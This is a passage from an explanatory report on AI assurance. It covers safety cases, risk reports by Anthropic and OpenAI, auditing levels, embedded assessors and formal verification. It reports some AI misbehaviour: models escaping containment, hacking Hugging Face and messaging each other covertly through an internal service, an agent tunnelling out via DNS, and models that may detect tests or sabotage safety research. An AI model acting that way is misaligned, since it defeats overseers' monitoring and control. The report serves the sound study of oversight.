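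| 2. It made fewer serious errors than staff on past questions. | Markers compared its answers with staff answers on 3,000 questions drawn at random from last year's. | The developer had trained the model on some of those questions. |
| 3. Future questions will resemble past ones. | The mix of topics has barely changed in five years. | A rival bank fails, and thousands of frightened customers ask whether their savings are protected. |
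| 4. The markers noticed the serious errors. | They found 58 of 60 errors that a supervisor had planted. | The planted errors were wrong numbers, but the model mostly goes wrong by leaving things out. |
| 5. The assistant will not change before the next test. | The developer has agreed to freeze the version. | The bank's own staff edit the instructions they give the model. |

The bank can respond to a defeater in several ways. It could write 200 questions about deposit protection and test the assistant on them, which might remove the worry about a failing rival. It could have the assistant pass all such questions to staff and narrow the top claim to match. Or it could decide that a banking panic before December is unlikely and record the possibility as a residual doubt, which the manager who approves the launch knowingly accepts.

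The step from the sub-claims to the top claim needs a defence too. All five sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false if, for example, customers asked the assistant questions they would never have asked a member of staff. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of gap because each line of the table looks fine on its own.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the bank is 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the argument needs all of them. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

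0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is false, although each looked solid.

The sub-claims may well not be independent. For example, a careless project manager could be responsible for both a bad sample and bad marking. The bank can still calculate a minimum probability that all five sub-claims are true. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than the sum of those chances, 25 per cent, and the probability that all five are true is at least 75 per cent. The maximum is 95 per cent, which applies if the same event would falsify all five and nothing else would falsify any of them. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the bank can say only that the probability is between 75 and 95 per cent.

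Longer arguments give much less assurance. If an argument has twenty premises, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the probability that all are true is 36 per cent if they are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not. For an argument with five equally doubtful premises, the bank would need 99 per cent confidence in each to guarantee at least 95 per cent confidence that all five are true.

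If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports the top claim, but the top claim may still be true, so a figure of 77 per cent doesn't mean that the assistant has a 23 per cent chance of being unsafe. The inputs are also uncertain. The bank can estimate its confidence in the second sub-claim from the sample, but its confidence in the third is somebody's judgement about next year.

A safety case is stronger when it has more than one line of argument, each enough to support the conclusion alone. If a bank has two such lines and is 90 per cent confident in each, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent if they are independent, but up to 10 per cent if one fault would break both. Reviewers therefore need to ask what the lines have in common.

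### Two of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of the company or its customers, for example by quietly weakening safety research, and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. It based this judgment mainly on the premises that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. For particular routes to harm, it also cited monitoring, access controls and human oversight.

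This structure is more robust than the bank's, because either main premise would rule out most of the routes if it held. But Anthropic relied heavily on the model's behaviour to support both premises, and a model that recognises tests could appear harmless in one set of tests and incapable in another. The premises could therefore both fail for the same reason, so multiplying their probabilities of failure would understate the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the verdict but disagreed with some of the reasoning, so its review supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the argument for it.

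Anthropic's later report, from August 2026, shows how much can depend on one premise when a model is near a threshold. One section covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't manage the results. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

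Anthropic and METR disagreed partly about wording. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR could read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

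A warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger, so METR could accept the verdict that the risk was low while doubting the premise. Someone who read only that outside reviewers agreed with the verdict would have missed that doubt. People outside Anthropic needed access to the private version to notice that the two versions differed, and the public learned of the difference about three months later.

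### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most safety cases concern a product that somebody wants to use. OpenAI has begun to apply the idea earlier, to training, after two incidents in which its models got out of environments meant to contain them. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes both incidents.

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through an internal service that supplied software components, and also used it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. If anyone had written a safety case with the premise "the models cannot reach the internet", the component service would have been a defeater, and probably not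 an obvious one.

On 20 September an agent in a training task found another way out by sending questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

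OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during that pause. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

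*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, describes the procedure. The documentation covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the safety argument, estimates the risk separately and presents both in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check that the argument is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected training.

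That last provision may be the most valuable because it treats the safety case as an argument that holds only under certain conditions and can suddenly become unsound.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the safety argument rests on different premises at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and internal messages, so the argument depends much more on how the model behaves. A sound safety case for training a model therefore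 gives only weak support for releasing it.

OpenAI can now also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide, so this would have shortened the September incident only if someone had given the order sooner.

### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular conclusion. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will look for reasons to release it, and a structured document can make those reasons look more impartial than they are.

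The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, missed a fire hazard. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fuel had probably ignited on a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed the safety case under the supervision of a Ministry of Defence team.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave recommended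 keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases", presumably so that authors would not start from the conclusion that a system is safe.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the assurance researchers whose distinction between safety and security Zhao borrowed, developed Assurance 2.0, a method that tries to counter this bias. Authors have to justify each step from sub-claims to claim, search for defeaters and record what they did about each one. They also have to ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false.

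The Nimrod's clean record was weak evidence that the aircraft was safe. Suppose a design flaw causes one fatal fire in every 100 years of the fleet's service, on average. A fleet with the flaw would still have about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without a fire, so the record would have been nearly as likely with the flaw as without it.

The method makes bias easier to find but does not remove it. An author who wants a particular answer can list weak defeaters and refute them all. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible addition because someone else chooses the objections, although that person works for the same company and may own shares in it.

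Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that work on safety cases has drifted towards producing documents, and that the people who sign them may not understand the system. AI tools could make this worse, because they can write long, coherent safety cases that nobody fully understands. People also tend to believe they understand something complicated until someone asks them to explain it step by step, so a reviewer may read a fluent safety case and wrongly believe she understands the system.

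Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, he adds that piling up claims can undermine confidence in the overall judgement. The arithmetic of twenty premises supports this. Explaining why the evidence supports the conclusion is more useful than adding another fifty pages of evidence.

Bloomfield proposes two additions to a safety case. An Understanding Basis would justify why people know enough about the system to make the decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person involved would state what they personally understand, so that others could challenge it. The adviser who had not read the Nimrod reports would have found this statement hard to write. The proposals are still in development, and there is no evidence yet that they catch bad safety cases. They would also be awkward for AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model fails. Developers who wrote an honest Understanding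 Basis for a new model might conclude that nobody understands it well enough, which would be useful to know before release.

### What an auditor's opinion promises

Companies want to present their accounts favourably, so investors rely on outside auditors. The accounting profession has learned to state how much confidence an auditor's work supports. ISAE 3000, its international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, distinguishes two levels of assurance.

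An auditor giving reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion. Someone auditing the bank's assistant would repeat some of the tests, inspect its permissions and re-mark a sample of answers. She could then write, "In our opinion, the assistant gives seriously wrong answers no more often than staff do, in all material respects." Accountants regard reasonable assurance as high but not absolute.

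For limited assurance, she does less work. She might interview the project team, read its test reports and follow up anything odd. She could then write only that nothing had come to her attention to make her believe the claim was false. This describes only what she noticed, so its value depends on how hard she looked. Many readers probably miss the difference between this and a statement that the claim is true, and researchers have run experiments to test whether they do.

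At both levels the auditor needs criteria to judge against. The bank's claim provides them, as accounting standards do for a company's profits. No comparable standard exists for the safety of a general-purpose model, so an auditor cannot responsibly give an opinion that such a model "is safe". She can give an opinion that the developer followed its own published safety policy, but the policy itself may be weak.

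*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most capable models and the companies that build them. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor must take on the company's word.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the most advanced existing practice and recommended it as a baseline. An AAL-1 auditor could report, for example, that a particular version resisted the auditor's attacks under the conditions the company described.

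AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to risks across the whole organisation. An auditor could then report on models the company uses only internally, or on whether managers follow their own procedures. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something significant, so no auditor can currently give that assurance about a leading AI developer. Even an AAL-4 audit could miss a model's hidden objective, because it addresses deception by the company, and an honest developer might not know the objective exists.

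Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor's opinion on a company's annual accounts does not go out of date in the same way, because the accounts describe a year that is over.

The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have an obvious interest in it because they do this kind of work and would do more under the proposal. People who have tried to audit AI companies know the most about what gets in the way, so this interest is not a strong reason to reject the levels. But it helps to explain why the proposal also calls for a body to audit the auditors.

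### Assessors inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

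For METR's first large report from this work, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied largely on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Progress has therefore probably sped up, but "twice as fast" is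 a rough figure.

A reader cannot check most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors reported that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

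Confidential evidence is normal in auditing. Investors do not see a financial auditor's working papers, but they can rely on licensing, common standards, inspections and the threat of a lawsuit. Readers of METR's conclusions have to rely mostly on METR's reputation.

Access also doesn't guarantee a good assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Tests are hard for outsiders to repeat when the evidence is available only inside the company.

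OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An assessor whose scope is OpenAI's monitoring system could report which gaps it found and when, but could not properly say whether the model helps fraudsters.

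METR now works inside both companies. This lets it compare them, but both companies' assessments may share any blind spot METR has.

### The White House accord

Outside audits will probably become more common. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

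An auditor's conclusions under such a pledge depend on the criteria she has. If no one has set a minimum standard for a company's internal controls, she can report on whether the company follows its own policies, or on particular tests, but she cannot say that the controls meet a minimum standard. Once a standard exists, she can give limited or reasonable assurance that the controls comply with it. The company's models could still fail in ways that the controls do not cover.

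A company that keeps the pledge will be able to say truthfully that it has an independent auditor, but people can't tell from that alone how much the auditor has examined. The company may have given the auditor eleven weeks of access to its internal records, or it may have signed the contract the day before.

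## What mathematical proof can establish

Safety cases and audits depend partly on somebody's judgement that the evidence supports the claim, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Engineers call the use of such proofs on computer systems formal verification. They write a precise statement about the system, model the system and its surroundings mathematically, and prove that the statement is true of the model. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

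### A heater that never exceeds 60 degrees

Suppose a controller reads a water tank's temperature once a minute and runs the heater for the next minute only if the reading is 58°C or lower. An engineer wants to prove that the water never gets hotter than 60°C. She assumes that the water starts at 60°C or below, that the sensor is exact, that the heater warms the water by at most 2°C a minute, and that the water does not warm up while the heater is off.

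Suppose a minute begins with the water at 60 degrees or below. If the water is at 58 or below, the heater runs, and the water ends the minute no hotter than 58 + 2 = 60. If it is above 58, the heater stays off and the water gets no hotter. Either way, the next minute also begins at 60 or below, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

This argument, a proof by induction, covers every possible sequence of temperatures, which no number of tests could do. But it does not establish that 60 degrees is the right limit. Water at 60 degrees can scald a person within seconds, so a tank that feeds a shower could be dangerous even if the controller works as the engineer proved.

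The proof also does not cover a faulty sensor. If the sensor reads 5 degrees low, the heater keeps running until the water passes 63, and the tank can reach 65. If the sensor sticks at 40, the heater never stops. The theorem is still true in both cases because it applies only to a tank with an exact sensor.

The engineer can make her proof apply to more tanks by assuming less. If she assumes only that the sensor reads within 5 degrees of the true temperature, and lowers the switching point to 53, the water still cannot pass 60. The drawback is that a sensor that reads 5 degrees high will now stop the heater once the water passes 48. The new proof still does not cover the sensor that sticks at 40.

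### Seventeen million lines

Until recently, the length of formal proofs severely limited what people could verify. AI has changed this quickly, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

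The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked it. Using several checkers matters because any checker can have a bug, as Lean itself has. Two of the checkers each come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

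*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors. Rubinstein was also writing a guide for human readers. Its 22 November draft ran to 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the theorem was true before they had a complete explanation of why.

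People could know what Alpöge had proved without reading all 17 million lines of code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 files support it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless Lean version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although nobody could prove it.

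A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. Xena reports that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, even though nobody has proved it. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it would mean for a general-purpose model to be safe. As proofs become easier to produce, the harder problem for safety is deciding what to prove.

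### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The table applies this scheme to the water heater and to two of the paper's examples.

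| Part | Water heater | Machine that makes DNA to order | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute. | How DNA sequences relate to disease | What readers will do with each reply, and what will happen to them |
| Specification | The water never exceeds 60 degrees. | The machine rejects sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. | The chatbot never gives harmful advice. |
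| Verifier | The proof by induction | A check that each order's risk is below a set limit | Nobody knows how to build one. |

The proposal allows for errors in the world model. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A guarantee proved for n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If a system takes one step a minute and ε is 1 in 10,000, this minimum is about 87 per cent over a day and about 36 per cent over a week. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period at a time, monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready. Shorter periods make each guarantee stronger, but the risk still accumulates from one period to the next unless someone corrects the world model.

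The verifier cannot provide ε, because it does not check the world model against reality. Somebody has to estimate ε by making that comparison. Under the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 independent observations without a discrepancy to show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below 1 in 10,000.

### The critics and the reply

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that showing this is not feasible for the threats that matter most. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate years of activity in a human body of some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of activity in a single,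 unusually simple cell.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be imprecise if it errs on the safe side, as the engineer's did when she allowed for an inexact sensor. For example, a DNA screener could reject the sequence of any virus that codes for a protein that might let it into a human cell. The screener would not need to predict the course of an illness, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

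That answers the demand for a complete simulation well, but the rule covers only viruses that need to enter cells. A sequence that codes for a toxin would need another rule, which someone would have to think of. Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit makes them easier to challenge but doesn't make them more likely to be true.

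Some of the disagreement is about how strong the proposed guarantee is. Dickson understands the proposal's supporters to be offering failure rates of zero. In a comment, Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. The proposed guarantee is weaker than "guaranteed safe" suggests, which is a reason to be careful with the name.

Harm to people is harder to specify than temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world. Developers could instead require a chatbot never to give advice it "believes" is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also use something measurable that usually accompanies harm, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system that optimises for fewer complaints might make it difficult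 to complain.

Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and a developer cannot know in advance where a chatbot's reply will end up. Ammann largely agrees about chatbots. She thinks natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety, and recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains.

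She also wants it to contain AI systems that can exploit human psychology. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This is a serious difficulty if the AI answers people in ordinary language, but less of one if it can return only a solution to a narrow engineering problem.

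Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but particular cases may still be manageable. Similarly, no program can decide every mathematical statement, yet Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

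### What developers have built since

A £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) may be the largest attempt to put the proposal into practice. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would reduce the risks of other AI systems, with guarantees like those people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple directed the programme, and Ammann later took over.

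The plan has changed considerably. The programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

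ARIA does not attribute any of these changes to failed modelling. But the programme has moved away from the physical systems that critics thought hardest to model, so it will not test their objection soon. It is now building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and verify software, and Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

Other researchers have applied proof to AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking system. A company can turn some of its policies into precise rules about these calls, such as requiring an agent to check a customer's identity before it issues a refund. *VeriGuard* (2025) checks an agent's policies and actions against safety specifications that someone has already written, and reports that this reduced successful attacks to near zero. It leaves the automatic generation of specifications to future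 research.

Writing those specifications is the main difficulty, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. When a translation is wrong, an agent can comply perfectly with a rule that nobody intended.

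Dantas and colleagues also found that blocking individual actions may not make the whole task safe. In a single study, software blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

*Soteria* (2026), published a few months later, verifies whole plans before an agent carries them out and enforces the rules while it works. Its agents broke none of the formal rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best alternatives. This is strong evidence that safety rules don't have to make agents useless. However, the result covers only violations of the formal rules. An agent that checks a customer's password before issuing a refund has followed the rule even if a thief typed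 the password.

### Software components and small networks

Proof already works well for software with a clearly defined job. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of them was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business has proved security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, and engineers test, rather than prove, that the real code matches the model by running both on the same inputs.

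Even perfect software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified the landing software before the rover reached Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

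Researchers can also prove properties of small neural networks. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes x + y, and a second computes x − y, or gives 0 if that is negative. The output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The first value must be between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must be between −1 and 2 for all such inputs.

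This is a valid proof, but the bound is loose, because the output is never below 0. The calculation allows one unit to be at its lowest while the other is at its highest, which no pair of inputs can produce. In a large network, the bound can get looser with each layer until it is useless, and exact methods take far more computation. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is far too large for existing tools to verify usefully. Also, a proof that ignores how computers round numbers would apply to a slightly different model from the one people use.

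AI may eventually overcome the problem of size. But without a world model, a proof about a chatbot can only cover what text it outputs for a given text input. For example, a developer could protect credit card details with a filter that is proven to block every reply containing a 16-digit number, but a user could get around it by asking the model to spell out the digits as words.

Proof is more useful for the ordinary code around a model, because that code is smaller and its task is clearer. The bank with the savings assistant could prove that no message a customer could type can make the assistant transfer money, if ordinary software controls access to the payment system. The proof would not protect a customer who moved her own savings because the assistant had wrongly told her that they were uninsured.

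## How the wording of a claim changes what readers believe

A bank that has proved something about its savings assistant has to tell its customers, usually in a sentence or two. The wording can affect how well customers understand what the bank has proved, how much they trust the bank, and whether they are willing to use the assistant. In experiments on drugs, vaccines, statistics and AI, these three outcomes often change independently. Some wording makes people trust a source more but accept its product less.

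### What people add to "approved"

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin tested short explanations about drug approval in a trial with 2,944 US adults. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39 per cent believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 per cent that it approves only drugs without serious side effects, though the FDA promises neither.

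The participants then chose between two cholesterol drugs, one approved because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. They also chose between two heartburn drugs, one new and one that the FDA had approved eight years earlier. For each pair, Schwartz and Woloshin randomly assigned people to read nothing more, a short explanation, or the explanation plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for. The explanation for the cholesterol drugs was that an improved test result does not always mean a healthier patient, and the one for the heartburn drugs was that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe.

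An explanation raised the share of people choosing the drug that reduced heart attacks from 59 to 71 per cent, and the share choosing the older heartburn drug from 34 to 53 per cent. Adding advice made no further difference, so people could apparently work out what to do from the explanation alone. But nearly half still chose the new heartburn drug after reading why its safety was less certain.

These choices were hypothetical, and Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. A patient whose doctor has just recommended the new drug may well take it. The results cover only decisions, so they do not show whether people trusted the FDA more or less afterwards.

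Numbers can help as well as explanations. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, describe a one-page table that lists how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a drug. In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68 per cent of those who saw advertisements with the table chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw ordinary advertisements. In another study, 97 per cent could read the percentages correctly. (Both researchers hold shares in a company they co-founded, Informulary, which they declared as a conflict of interest.)

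Patients and doctors also overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative reduction in risk. Schwartz and Woloshin criticise an advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor that promised to cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years, the risk was 2.8 per cent without the drug and 1.5 per cent with it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. An AI developer could mislead people in the same way by announcing that a new filter halves the number of successful attacks, since the success rate might have fallen from 80 to 40 per cent or from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent.

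### Ranges and hedges

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five tests of this concern: four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 people on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, some read that an official report had put the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings across all three topics.

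| What people read about uncertainty | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A verbal hedge | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Psychologists usually report such gaps as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual answers typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The hedge reduced trust in the number by 0.75. The range reduced it by 0.17, which could have been chance. The hedge also slightly reduced trust in the writers, though not in the second experiment, while the range did not affect it.

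This comparison is a little unfair to the verbal hedge, which gave readers less information than the numerical range. The range extended only about 5 per cent either side of the estimate, but someone who reads "somewhat higher or lower" may imagine a much bigger error. If so, it was reasonable for them to trust the number less.

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the width of the range. This had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. People noticed the range but apparently could not tell whether it was wide. An AI developer that publishes a range for a failure rate would probably also have to explain whether the range is wide enough to matter.

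A larger experiment had similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics and found that including a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in the source.

These averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies, 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite. The share who react badly could be larger for AI, because a developer that reports its own model's failure rate has a product to sell, while an official who counts tigers gains little from a high or low figure. Three-quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll also already had little or no trust in the leaders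 of AI companies.

### Candour about drawbacks

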